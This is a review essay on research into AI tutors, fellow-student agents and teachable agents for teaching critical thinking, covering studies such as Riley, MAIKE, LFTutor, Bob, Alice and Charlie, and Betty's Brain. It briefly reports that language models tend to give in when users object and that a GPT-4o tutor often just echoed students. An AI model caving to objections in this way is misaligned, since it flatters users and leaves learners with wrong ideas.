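The scripted characters mostly argued with each other and left the student to judge. With a language model, designers can build a fellow student who argues with the learner directly. In one approach, constructive controversy, the partners share a goal, criticise each other's ideas but not each other, and change their minds when they hear a good reason. This approach lies between a debate, which each side tries to win, and a friendly discussion, in which everyone looks for agreement.

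Language models tend to give in when a user objects, which makes them poor partners for disagreement. In *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents*, Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a model disagree. They recruited 144 undergraduates online and asked them to prepare arguments on questions such as "Can good intentions exonerate one from bad outcomes?" Each student picked a side and worked with two AI characters, one after the other. Both characters started from the opposite view, but each was meant to help the student build the best case for the side the student had picked.

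The characters, Taylor and Riley, ran on the same version of GPT-4. Taylor received a single set of instructions at the start and could then respond freely. If students argued, Taylor argued back, and if they asked for a finished argument, Taylor usually supplied one. The researchers gave Riley a moderator, a separate run of the model that judged whether the conversation contained too little or too much conflict. Riley kept pressing an objection or looked for common ground, depending on the moderator's judgment. Riley also had an invented background and values that supplied reasons for the objections. A student who asked Riley for a new argument too soon might have to defend the current one first.

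Students took more turns with Riley and tended to spend longer on the task, but they did not write stronger arguments. One complained that Riley "gets sidetracked", while others enjoyed the challenge. Tanprasert and colleagues sorted the students into 77 efficiency-driven learners, who wanted control and quick progress, and 67 curiosity-driven learners, who liked having their views tested. The efficiency-driven group felt more in control with Taylor and scored higher on the variety of their arguments. Of the 67 curiosity-driven learners, 56 preferred Riley.

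The researchers sorted students into types partly by what they wrote after working with both characters, so a student who praised Riley's challenges was more likely to count as curiosity-driven. To match students with characters in a course, a teacher would need a way to identify each student's type before the lesson.

The study measured engagement, students' opinions and the quality of their arguments, but not learning. Graded arguments are closer to critical thinking than ratings of enjoyment, but students wrote them with the character's help and were not tested afterwards without it. The study also had no group that worked alone or with an agreeable character. The results suggest that more persistent disagreement can lengthen a conversation without improving the work. Today's much stronger models may raise better objections than GPT-4 did, but finding out whether students learn from those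 objections would take a new experiment.

### Should a character mislead students on purpose?

A drawback of staged contradictions is that at least one character has to say something false. Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, cite research showing that people who meet false statements are more likely to remember misinformation later. Checking whether the statements are true can reduce this effect. A student who hears Chris defend a bad control group may remember the defence and forget that it was wrong, especially if nobody asked the student to examine it.

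Lehman replies that the participants were consenting volunteers rather than actual students, that an ethics board approved the experiments, and that the characters corrected every false statement before participants left. This defends the experiments well, but not a school that uses the same method in a graded course. The timing of the corrections matters too. D'Mello and Graesser describe corrections over the course of the conversations, but in the two-student experiment and in Lehman's dissertation, the corrections came only after the final tests. A classroom character should correct a false claim in the same conversation, once the student has chosen a side and given reasons.

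A tutor that gives false feedback is harder to defend. In an earlier thesis, *Promoting Learning by Inducing and Scaffolding Cognitive Disequilibrium and Confusion*, Lehman had a tutor character tell some students that their correct answers were wrong. This confused them, and under certain conditions they became better at applying what they had learned to new situations. But students rely on feedback to find their mistakes. If they discover that a tutor sometimes gives false feedback, they have good reason to distrust its accurate feedback too.

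Designers can create disagreement without deceiving anyone. In Lehman's second experiment, students were asked to convince an imaginary newcomer who disagreed with them, which requires no false statement about the study. Tanprasert and colleagues used questions on which reasonable people differ. Designers can also tell students in advance that a character will argue on purpose. When Tanprasert and colleagues told some students this, it had no consistent effect overall. However, the efficiency-driven students who were told wrote weaker arguments, mainly because they addressed fewer objections. They may have taken the character's challenges less seriously because they knew the challenges were part of the exercise.

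Students may also simply believe the tutor. They can then get the correct answer without thinking when the tutor is right, and may adopt the mistake when the tutor is wrong. The evidence for this is mixed. In Lehman's first experiment, students chose the right answer about equally often whether the tutor gave it (66 percent) or Chris did (68 percent). But when they had to write an argument, they made a correct claim 54 percent of the time if the tutor had been right and only 44 percent if the tutor had been wrong. Students also followed a tutor and a fellow student who were both wrong more readily than they followed two wrong fellow students, although these results come from separate experiments. A cautious designer would let two fellow students disagree and withhold the tutor's opinion until the student has answered.

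The remaining problem is when to help a confused student. Lehman surveyed 105 undergraduates and found that confused students most wanted more information. In recordings, expert human tutors usually responded to confusion by explaining. But a character that explains immediately removes the student's reason to deliberate. The physics-tutoring researcher Kurt VanLehn and colleagues recommended asking a stuck student to reason towards an answer and then explain it, and supplying the answer only if this fails.

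Lehman's first experiment suggests that the help should not come too late either. Students who had the text while they wrote their arguments did better on all three tests than students who received it afterwards. Having the text while writing let them look up the purpose of a control group when they needed it to answer Dr. Williams.

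## Does a chatbot that asks questions improve critical thinking?

Lehman's students all consulted the same explanatory text when they discussed the same topic. A tutor built on a language model can instead read what each student has written and ask about its weakest point. Two trials, each with 90 learners, report that such chatbots improved critical thinking. However, a classroom study that compared a Socratic chatbot with a closely matched alternative found no difference in how many students improved their essays, and two small studies lasting most of a semester found no change in critical-thinking scores. All these studies tested chatbots as tutors, and none set out to test whether the tutor's name, face or personality mattered.

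### How MAIKE chooses its next question

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) presents MAIKE, a chatbot that questions secondary-school students about their argumentative essays and is instructed not to supply arguments or wording. The paper gives the example of an invented student who argues that AI makes learning easier because it gives answers quickly, and adds, "Getting the right answer means we have learned."

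When the student submits the essay, the language model marks each part of the argument as a stance (the main position), a claim that supports the stance, a premise that gives a reason, or a rebuttal that presents another side. It labels each part strong or weak, lists anything missing and picks out the two weakest parts. It also rates the whole essay on whether its reasons are relevant and sufficient (logical cogency), whether it is clear and persuasive (rhetorical effectiveness), and whether it treats other views fairly (dialectical reasonableness). The student sees none of these judgements. In the example, the model flags the sentence about right answers because it equates a correct answer with learning.

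Four question generators, each a separate prompt to the same model, then write a pool of eight questions. One generator asks about weak passages and must quote them, while each of the others covers one trait of the whole essay. A judge prompt then picks one question. It prioritizes questions that address a diagnosed weakness, then questions the student can answer without research. It also considers scope, repetition, Socratic form and clarity. For this essay it picks "How does getting the right answer show that you have learned?"

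The conversation starts in Think mode. The student replies that a right answer may only show that they copied it. MAIKE then updates its student model, a set of notes on what the student seems to understand and which issues remain open. The notes also record whether the student needs support, a clearer explanation of the question or help returning to the topic. MAIKE turns these notes into a one-line plan, drafts three replies and selects one. Each reply may contain only one question, which can ask for clarification or probe the student's assumptions, evidence, viewpoint, implications or the question itself. Here MAIKE asks what would show learning beyond copying. The student suggests explaining why the answer works and solving a similar problem without AI.

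The student then presses a button to enter Write mode, which would otherwise begin after five turns. MAIKE asks how the claim should change. The student decides to keep the point about speed, say that a quick answer alone doesn't show learning, and add the two checks. MAIKE then takes another question from the pool. Whenever the student resubmits the essay, the program compares the new version with the old one in light of the conversation, diagnoses the essay again, and writes eight new questions.

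Write mode exists because students often don't act on the help they get. A student could have an excellent conversation about copying and still leave the original sentence unchanged. Favero and colleagues cite logs from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no revisions after receiving AI feedback.

The scripted Dr. Quinn in Operation ARIES steered students towards an answer an author had written in advance. MAIKE has no such answer, so students can reach conclusions that nobody planned. But it doesn't check facts, so a student could build a well-organized argument on a false statistic without MAIKE pointing out the error. MAIKE is prompted to help students learn to ask such questions themselves, yet it writes eight new ones for every resubmission, however much the student has improved.

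### What students did with MAIKE

In an earlier study, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested a Socratic chatbot in conversations with a simulated student and found that it supported reflection and critical thinking better than standard chatbots did. Such a test can show how a tutor behaves, but not whether people learn from it.

In June and July 2026 the group tried MAIKE in Theory of Knowledge classes at four Swiss secondary schools. The 65 students who agreed to share their data were 17 years old on average, and most wrote in English as a second language. They spent about 30 minutes alone writing an essay on the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?" and then about an hour revising it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 31 students to MAIKE and 34 to a control chatbot, and introduced both as "the chatbot".

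The control chatbot used the same language model as MAIKE, with the same screen, buttons, and Think and Write modes, and was also instructed not to supply answers or essay text. It worked from a single tutoring prompt, without MAIKE's diagnosis, question pool, student model or review of revisions. The study is therefore a demanding test of those components. It can't show whether Socratic questioning works, because the control chatbot could also ask questions.

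Two teachers graded the essays as weak, fair or good on five traits, without knowing which chatbot a student had used or which draft came first. They agreed no more often than chance would predict on two traits, the use of evidence and the fair treatment of other views. The researchers dropped both, which is a loss because they are central to critical thinking. The remaining score combined cogency, rhetorical effectiveness and rebuttal.

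The researchers excluded three students who had barely attempted the task. Of the rest, 12 of 30 MAIKE students (40 percent) and 13 of 32 control students (41 percent) improved their total score. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −25 to +24 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a useful advantage for either chatbot. The three-grade scale was also too coarse to register small improvements.

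Only 5 MAIKE students improved on cogency, the trait closest to sound reasoning, compared with 11 control students. That gap could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that the more elaborate tutor improved students' reasoning. Total scores fell for three control students and no MAIKE students, but three cases are too few to support a conclusion.

The conversations differed more than the essays. With MAIKE, 56 percent of students' messages dealt with the argument itself, compared with 44 percent in the control group, where students more often asked about wording, grammar or where to put things. Counting only messages about ideas or surface matters, the share about ideas averaged 62 percent per student with MAIKE and 48 percent with the control. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, because the p-value was 0.087 after the researchers corrected for testing several such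 shares.

After an edit, control students ended that round of conversation 80 percent of the time, whereas MAIKE students did so 63 percent of the time and otherwise usually kept talking. MAIKE students who more often followed a message about ideas with a substantive edit tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.49, compared with −0.14 in the control group). Neither the number of messages about ideas nor the number of substantive edits predicted gains on its own in the MAIKE group (correlations of 0.05 and 0.08).

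These results are only tentative evidence that reflection improves essays when students turn their ideas into edits. The researchers examined 13 measures in 62 students, so one or two could stand out by chance. They also counted an edit as following an idea even if it concerned a different part of the essay. Control students who turned ideas into edits gained nothing from it, which is odd if doing so generally improves essays.

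*Maike* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the design, described a plan to measure students' independent writing and critical thinking. The classroom study measured neither. Students wrote the final essay with access to the chatbot, so even a clear improvement would have shown only what they could do with help.

### Where Socratic chatbots go wrong

The quality of a tailored question depends on how accurately the chatbot has identified the problem in the writer's reasoning. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool that maps the claims and reasons in an essay and checks whether each reason supports its claim. One version highlights the logical flaws and explains them. The other is a Socratic chatbot that asks about one flaw at a time and attaches a reminder to the text only after the writer has described the problem.

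The tool correctly judged whether the logic held in 87 percent of 100 short pairs of statements. At that rate, it would misjudge about one step in an essay with eight logical steps. A pilot with seven people collected opinions but didn't test anyone's reasoning. One participant complained that the chatbot had asked something the next sentences already answered. MAIKE could make the same kind of mistake, and because it hides its diagnosis, a student can't easily tell whether a question is probing or mistaken.

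Language models also have trouble staying in the role. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tutored simulated students who believed a fallacious argument. The tutor merely repeated what the student had said in 60 percent of the conversations, and never openly challenged the student in 53 percent. In 90 percent, it relied on one piece of advice, to consider the broader context and a balanced perspective.

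Their own system, LFTutor, works in four steps. Suppose a student says that a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. Using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, the program divides the argument into a claim (the candidate is unfit), grounds (the friend's scandals) and a warrant, the often unstated assumption that connects them (a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate).

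- **Compare.** The program checks the reply against a list of earlier points of disagreement, and asks for a new argument if the student is repeating an old one.
- **Diagnose.** It decides whether the student wants an explanation, lacks evidence, lacks a warrant, or has given a complete but faulty argument.
- **Choose.** It picks one matching strategy: explain the flaw, ask for evidence, question the assumption or refute the argument.
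- **Verify.** A second model checks that the reply follows the strategy, and sends it back if it doesn't.

In 1,000 simulated conversations, a plain GPT-4o tutor held its position in only 9 percent. A longer prompt that described the common failings raised this to 48 percent, and LFTutor reached 88 percent. Without the checking step, the share of conversations in which the tutor properly asked for evidence fell from 96 to 55 percent. These results suggest that telling a model to be Socratic may not be enough, though newer models may need less supervision than GPT-4o did.

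Twenty people then debated with both LFTutor and the plain tutor for five to ten rounds each. On a five-point scale, they rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 and the plain tutor's at 3.35. Shi and colleagues didn't report whether participants became better at spotting fallacies, so it's unclear whether they learned more from LFTutor.

The distinction matters because a chatbot can persuade people without teaching them how to reason. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people talked with an AI that used evidence to persuade them about news items. Their ability to detect misinformation improved by 21 percent while they had the AI's help, but later declined by 15.3 percent when they judged new items without it. That AI persuaded rather than questioned, so the result doesn't count directly against Socratic tutors.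 LFTutor falls between the two because it asks questions but starts from the position that the text is flawed.

Students' answers can also lead a chatbot tutor to ask fewer questions. *Can AI Teach Like Socrates?* describes a one-hour physics lesson in Singapore in which 19 students talked with a chatbot. When they gave vague or off-topic answers, it tended to explain more and question less. Students who struggle to put their reasoning into words may therefore get the least practice at doing so. *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces*, published by the education website Edutopia, describes a similar problem one writer had with Study Mode, a setting that is supposed to guide students through questions and steps. It answered a request for calculus help with the equivalent of two pages of dense text, and it did worst with an argument essay.

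### Trials that measured critical thinking

Study Mode nevertheless produced one of the most favourable results. *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* reports a randomised trial with 90 tenth-graders in three groups. The first was a control group. The second was taught through Argument-Driven Inquiry, a form of science teaching in which students investigate a question and defend their conclusions with evidence. The third was taught the same way but also used Study Mode. Students took tests of scientific argumentation and critical thinking before and after the trial.

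Students who used Study Mode gained more on both tests than either of the other groups, after adjustment for starting scores. They also reported more confidence in their abilities and more cognitive engagement, but their self-regulation did not improve significantly more than that of the other groups. This may be because a tutor that chooses each question gives students little practice in planning their own work, but with 90 students in three groups, the trial could also have missed a modest gain.

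*AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots* (Namaziandost and Feng Teng, 2026) provides the comparison that best isolates Socratic questioning. The researchers randomly assigned 90 male learners of English at Iranian language institutes to a Socratic chatbot, a generic chatbot or no AI. The Socratic group gained more than both other groups in critical thinking, argumentation and epistemic beliefs (beliefs about what knowledge is and how people acquire it). Access to AI alone can't explain the difference, because the generic group also had a chatbot. The result may not apply to other learners, and these learners' argumentation scores might have risen partly because their English improved.

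Studies of writing have found similar results, though they tested essays rather than critical thinking in general. Favero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang of second-language writers who used an assistant that only asked questions, all from a fixed bank. These students improved their use of evidence and counterarguments more than students who received ordinary feedback from peers and teachers, but not the clarity of their main position. In *Transforming Generative AI into a Cognitive Scaffold* (2026), 64 first-year students in Uzbekistan wrote argumentative essays over eight weeks with either conventional or Socratic AI help. The Socratic group improved its argument structure more.

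A German study found a difference in what students reported but not in their work. *Using Socratic AI to Support Research Question Development Among Pre-Service Biology Teachers* (Degen, 2026) compared 36 trainee teachers at the University of Kassel who used a Socratic tutor to 29 who used a chatbot with no teaching instructions. The sessions ran for about three weeks in summer 2025, and participants attended fewer than two on average. They drafted research questions and refined them with the AI, and two independent raters judged the results.

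In Degen's *AI-mediated instructional guidance* (2026), students' research questions improved somewhat whether they used a Socratic tutor or an ordinary chatbot, with no detectable difference between the two groups. Students with the Socratic tutor reported more reflection and independent thinking, after some initial irritation, while those with the ordinary chatbot valued its speed and immediate usefulness. Students' reports of their own reflection are weak evidence of it, but other research has recorded changes in behaviour. In *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (2026), students solving science problems often told a general-purpose chatbot to translate, format or answer, but reasoned, summarised and revised more with a Socratic chatbot.

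Two studies followed a single group over a longer period. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 undergraduates in a one-semester statistics course in the United States. Students thought about a problem alone, discussed it with ChatGPT using a Socratic prompt, and then reported how their thinking had changed. Part of each assignment's grade depended on how well they had used ChatGPT as a thinking partner. Their statistics results rose, as did their self-ratings on eight of nine measures of understanding and using AI. Their scores on the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal did not change.

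One possible reason appears in the chat logs. Zahra and colleagues found that students most often used ChatGPT to confirm what they already had, rather than for dialogue. A student who asks "Is this right?" and gets a yes has had little practice in judging arguments, even if the chatbot was given a Socratic prompt.

The other study, *An innovative Socratic method-based artificial intelligence platform for healthcare education* by Li, Yorke and colleagues, involved 31 master's students in Hong Kong. They used the Socratic Playground, a tutor built on GPT-4, in five classes between weeks 3 and 12 of their course, and could also use it at home. Their general self-efficacy, or belief that they can cope with difficulties, rose from 27.7 to 29.8 on a scale from 10 to 40. Their critical thinking scores barely changed, from 17.0 to 17.3 on a scale from 7 to 21.

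Both results are weak evidence about the chatbot's effect. Students rated their own critical thinking on a seven-item questionnaire, which may have missed real improvement in their reasoning. Only 23 students gave scores at the start, compared with 31 at the end, and the analysis treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different people. The rise in self-efficacy could partly reflect who happened to answer. The study also had no comparison group, and students may grow more confident during any course.

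### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their comparison groups differed. In the Study Mode trial, the best-performing group had everything the inquiry group had, plus a tutor that could respond to each student. The result supports adding Study Mode to such lessons, but a chatbot that simply explained things might have helped just as much. In the MAIKE study, both chatbots had instructions to withhold answers, so there was much less difference to detect.

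This can't explain everything, because the Iranian and German studies both compared a Socratic chatbot with an ordinary one and reached different results. The choice of measure may matter more. Raters in the German study judged research questions that students had refined with AI, and an ordinary chatbot can improve a research question by rewriting it. Two equally good questions might therefore reflect different amounts of student thinking. Only a test taken without the chatbot can separate the student's thinking from the chatbot's help.

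Tests close to the training are also easier to improve on. Students who spend their lessons defending scientific claims with evidence have practised much of what a test of scientific argumentation requires. The Watson-Glaser test covers inference, assumptions, deduction, interpretation and the evaluation of arguments, and a statistics course exercises only some of these. The lack of improvement on it is therefore weaker evidence against the chatbot, but still a reason to doubt that a Socratic chatbot in one subject will produce better thinkers in general.

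Short lessons may explain some of the weak results, since an hour with MAIKE is unlikely to change how a 17-year-old reasons. But the two studies that lasted most of a semester also found no gain in critical thinking. More time may help only if students spend it reasoning, which the students who used ChatGPT to check their answers often did not do.

Small samples make both kinds of result unreliable. A trial with 30 students in each of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a teaching method. When a trial this small finds a significant effect, it often overestimates the effect's size, because only an unusually large difference between the groups reaches statistical significance.

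Novelty may also have favoured the Socratic chatbots. In the Study Mode trial, only one group got a new tool, and students may work harder for a few weeks when something is new. Giving a comparison group an ordinary chatbot controls for this less well than it seems to, because many students already use one every day, while a chatbot that refuses to answer is still unusual.

In a more convincing trial, both groups would use the same language model and study the same material, but one group's chatbot could explain the material and the other's could only ask questions. Some weeks later, the students would judge unfamiliar arguments without AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 students in each group, more than five times as many as in either group of the MAIKE study.

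## Do students learn more with an AI fellow student or an AI tutor?

The chatbots in those trials all played the tutor. Few experiments have compared a tutor directly with a fellow student. In a recent one, students did better with the tutor, but the difference could have been due to chance. They did best with both, though not significantly better than with the tutor alone. Researchers have studied teachable agents, which students learn by teaching, for longer, and the benefits seem to depend on the guidance students get while they teach. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and science, and none from a test of critical thinking.

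### What each role can offer

A tutor knows the answer, so it can spot a mistake and correct it before the student builds on it. This matters because in Lehman's experiments, students who had to defend an opinion with no reliable source of information scored barely above chance when they later had to design a study.

An AI fellow student has less authority than a tutor, which gives the student a reason to check what it says. Finding its mistakes is the skill a critical-thinking lesson teaches, whereas in mathematics it is one way to reach the right method. Experiments in mathematics may therefore underestimate how much a fallible fellow student helps people learn critical thinking.

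They may also understate the risk. A student can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but has no similar check for a bad argument about breakfast. If nobody in the conversation knows better, the student may leave convinced by Maya. A teachable agent carries a similar risk, because a student who misunderstands the topic will teach the misunderstanding.

### Bob, Alice and Charlie

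In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested both roles with three characters built on GPT-5.2. Bob, the tutor, gave hints, feedback and encouragement without simply supplying solutions. The other two were fellow students. Alice understood the concepts but made arithmetic mistakes, while Charlie calculated accurately but sometimes misunderstood the concepts.

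One problem was to find the average speed of a round trip driven at 30 miles per hour one way and 50 the other. Charlie might take the midpoint, 40, but the car spends longer on the slow leg, so the correct answer is 37.5. Alice might see this and divide the total distance by the total time, but make a mistake in the division.

Each participant worked on two of five problem types, at about the level of the SAT, the American college admissions test. They first answered a problem alone and then had a five-minute lesson on it, in one of four conditions:

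- **No agents.** Participants got no lesson or feedback and went straight to the next problem.
- **Peers only.** Alice or Charlie presented a solution, and the other pointed out the error and offered an alternative.
- **Tutor only.** Bob commented on the participant's answer and asked follow-up questions.
- **Tutor and peers.** Bob gave feedback to all three learners and put questions to the participant and the peers in turn.

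After the lessons, participants played Tetris for a minute and then took an unassisted test with the same two types of problem but different numbers, such as speeds of 40 and 60. The table gives approximate results.

| Condition | Correct on the unassisted test | Said they had learned something |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 42% | 43% |
| Peers only | 48% | 70% |
| Tutor only | 59% | 83% |
| Tutor and peers | 65% | 79% |

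The tutor, Bob, clearly helped. Participants did significantly better with Bob than with no agents, and with all three characters than with only the peers. The peers' contribution is uncertain. Participants did not do significantly better with the peers alone than with no agents (p = 0.347), and adding the peers to the tutor made no significant difference (p = 0.307). The difference between the tutor and the peers fell just short of significance (p = 0.066).

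The results still suggest that peers may help, because their presence was associated with a gain of about 6 percentage points both with and without Bob. Averaging the two comparisons gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −2 to 14 points, so either a modest benefit from peers or no benefit is plausible. The same calculation gives an estimated gain of 17 points from the tutor, with an interval of roughly 9 to 25.

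Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues had planned a statistical model that accounts for each person answering two questions, but it failed to converge (the software could not find a stable estimate). They compared the conditions in pairs instead, and their figures appear to treat every answer as if it came from a different person. Someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the other right too, so two answers from one person provide less information than answers from two people.

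The sample was also much smaller than planned. Kumar and colleagues recruited 614 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, but only 315 passed the checks for attention and authenticity. They suspect that many of the others were automated agents. The four conditions remained about equal in size, which makes it less likely that the exclusions favoured one of them. But each condition had only about 80 people, and would need at least 500 to give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between the tutor and the full group.

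The conditions also differed in more than the characters' roles. Bob responded to the participant's own answer, while Alice and Charlie mostly discussed each other's. In the peers-only condition, nobody could say with authority which solution was right. The tutor's lead may come from reliable feedback rather than from being a teacher, and a well-informed fellow student might help students as much.

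### Which mistakes people notice

Participants who had only Alice and Charlie rated the test as easier than participants with Bob or with no agents did, but they scored only slightly better than the group with no agents. Watching two people solve a problem may make it feel simpler than it is. This would be a serious side effect in a critical-thinking lesson, since an important part of critical thinking is knowing when one's own judgement is unreliable.

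They also rated Alice more harshly than Charlie on nearly every quality, including competence and trustworthiness. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because a wrong sum is easier to notice than a misunderstood concept. If so, people judged the characters by how visible their mistakes were rather than how serious. A class would then lose trust in a fellow student who misreads a percentage in the breakfast study but might still trust one who confuses correlation with cause.

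The experiment made distrust easier than it would be in many lessons, because it introduced each character with a short description of its weakness. Participants knew in advance, for example, that Alice sometimes got her sums wrong. A student who has to discover that Maya is unreliable has a harder and more realistic task.

A second experiment by the same group is less relevant to the question of roles, though its tasks were closer to critical thinking. People wrote one argumentative and one creative essay with no AI, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that had different jobs. For the argumentative essay, one assistant dealt with counterarguments and persuasion, and the other with logic and evidence. Of 419 recruits, 247 produced two usable essays. Essays written with one or two assistants received higher grades from GPT-5.2 than those written without AI, with no significant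 difference between the one-assistant and two-assistant groups.

Using two assistants preserved more variety in people's ideas than using one. People who wrote with one assistant produced ideas more similar to one another's than people who wrote alone, while those with two assistants did not. But more people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants, and one complained that ChatGPT "just kept suggesting counterarguments", which the researchers had assigned it to do. Nobody wrote another essay without help afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone became better at arguing.

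### Teaching Betty

A teachable agent is a character that the student teaches. The best-studied example is Betty's Brain, in which school pupils read about a science topic and teach it to a character called Betty. *From Design to Implementation to Practice a Learning by Teaching System* (Biswas, Segedy and Bunchongchit, 2015) reviews ten years of work on Betty's Brain.

Pupils teach Betty by drawing a causal map. Each box is a concept, and each arrow shows whether an increase in one thing raises or lowers another. Suppose a pupil draws three arrows: deforestation reduces the number of trees, trees reduce carbon dioxide, and carbon dioxide increases the heat the earth traps. If the pupil asks what happens when deforestation increases, Betty follows the arrows and in effect multiplies their signs:

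(−) × (−) × (+) = (+)

Betty answers that the trapped heat will increase. If the pupil had marked the second arrow as an increase, the result would be negative, and she would conclude that cutting down forests cools the earth. The pupil can ask Betty to explain her answer, see the chain of arrows behind it, and look for the faulty arrow.

Pupils can also have Betty take a quiz. A mentor character, Mr. Davis, grades it and gives advice if asked. Betty knows only what the pupil has taught her, so her score measures the pupil's map. Pupils can then see their own misunderstanding as Betty's mistake, which may be easier to face. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Chase and others of the "protégé effect", in which students who built maps to teach Betty put in more effort than students who built the same kind of map for themselves.

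The quiz had a drawback in an early trial with 50 high-achieving fifth-graders, aged about ten. Biswas, Leelawong and colleagues (2004), in *Incorporating Self Regulated Learning Techniques into Learning by Teaching Environments*, report that pupils who had the quiz tended to fix one arrow, retake the quiz, and fix another, working on the score rather than their understanding. Pupils who could only question Betty spent more time on her explanations and the reading, and they taught her as many valid causal links even though they never saw a correct answer.

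The researchers then made it harder for pupils to rush through teaching Betty. She sometimes remarked that an answer didn't seem to make sense, and she refused to take a quiz until the pupil had taught her enough and checked her reasoning with questions. Mr. Davis encouraged pupils to set goals and sent them back to the relevant reading before telling them what was wrong. These prompts were meant to help pupils regulate their own learning, though a character who doubts her own answer may also lead pupils to reflect on what they have taught her.

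To test the new version, the researchers divided 45 fifth-graders into three groups of 15, balanced by their earlier test scores. Mr. Davis tutored the first group, which worked without Betty, as they built a map to answer the quiz questions. The second group taught the ordinary Betty, and the third taught Betty with the self-regulation prompts. All three groups studied river ecosystems for six 45-minute sessions and improved on part of the test, with few differences in the quality of their maps.

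The differences appeared about seven weeks later. Pupils redrew the river map from memory, then studied the nitrogen cycle, a new topic, without the special prompts. The table shows the average number of items in their maps that matched an expert's map.

| Delayed test | Tutored by Mr. Davis | Taught Betty | Taught Betty with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| River map: causal links | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
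| Nitrogen map: concepts | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Nitrogen map: causal links | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Pupils who taught Betty without the prompts did not clearly do better than pupils who were tutored. Those who taught her with the prompts found significantly more causal links in the new topic than either of the other groups, though still only about one per pupil. This is stronger evidence for the prompts than for teaching. No group received the same prompts from a tutor, so pupils might have done as well with Mr. Davis's prompts and no Betty.

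### When pupils teach badly

Betty's Brain proved harder to use in ordinary classrooms than in small groups with researchers on hand. Biswas and colleagues review a study of 40 students in which 16 taught Betty a correct or nearly correct map, 6 made meaningful progress, and 18 made very little. Many could not pick out the causal relationship in a paragraph, which they would need to do before judging a causal claim. More advice from the characters didn't solve the problem. In another study, video recordings showed students ignored 77 percent of the feedback from Betty and Mr. Davis.

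Logs from 98 students show that they used the same software differently. The 24 most successful students changed or annotated their maps about once a minute, and 71 percent of these actions followed from something they had just read or seen in a quiz result. They also used most of the helpful information they found. Another five students, whom the researchers call confused guessers, spent a larger share of their time reading but seldom acted on what they read, and nearly three-quarters of their changes had no visible basis. The successful students had better reading skills, so learning by teaching may work best for students who need the least help.

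Betty's Brain comes closer to teaching critical thinking than a calculus tutor does, because pupils have to trace consequences and find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning. But they check their maps against accepted science. If the reading material said that breakfast raises grades, a pupil could draw that arrow on the map and Betty would answer correctly, even though the pupil had never asked whether the evidence justified the claim.

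### A novice who knows too much

Language models let students teach an AI in ordinary sentences, which matters for arguments that can't be drawn as boxes and arrows. *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains* (2025), a study in music education, describes older teachable agents as rigid because students often edited the agent's knowledge directly instead of discussing it. Other researchers have tried using language models as students in programming and, in *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (2026), vocabulary.

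*Chrysalis*, which describes a system for comparing teaching an AI agent with learning from one, cites some encouraging results. Love and colleagues found in 2025 that teaching an agent in free language worked better than teaching it by choosing from prepared sentences, although choosing was faster. Other studies found that teaching a language-model student improved learning. None of these studies covered critical thinking, and a benefit from explaining a chord or a loop may not carry over to judging evidence.

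The new agents also lack Betty's ignorance, which was her most useful property. A language model already knows why breakfast and grades might go together. If a student gives Leo a muddled explanation, the model can use its training to fill the gaps and answer correctly. Leo's good quiz score then doesn't measure how well the student taught, and the student will wrongly conclude that the explanation was clear.

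An AI character playing a student can show knowledge or reasoning that the student should not have, which *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls competence leakage. Even a correct answer can then spoil the exercise. Telling the model to act like a beginner addresses only the symptom because, as *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned.

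Models struggle to imitate other traits of students besides ignorance. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which instructors found language-model students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language, emotionally flat, and inconsistent from one turn to the next. Inconsistency may matter most to a student who is teaching. If Leo understands rival explanations in one reply and has forgotten them in the next, the student can't tell which of their own explanations worked.

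One remedy researchers are trying is machine unlearning, which changes the model itself so that it loses selected knowledge and can then relearn it from the student. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* takes this approach. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) instead uses the model's knowledge to predict what a particular learner would do next, since judging where that learner would go wrong requires knowing the right answer. The program keeps an estimate of what the learner currently understands and uses fixed rules to turn it into limits on the character's behaviour.

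On three sets of real student data, the spread of scores among HACHIMI-II's simulated students was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real spread than the best competing method's. This is a large improvement in realism, but it concerns answers to test questions. A teachable agent must also change its mind when, and only when, the student has given a good enough explanation.

Leakage could have affected Alice and Charlie too, since they were ordinary GPT-5.2 with instructions to make mistakes. Kumar and colleagues did not analyse the conversations in depth, so their results don't show how often each character made its intended kind of mistake. If the peers often solved the problems correctly, the experiment was a weak test of learning from errors.

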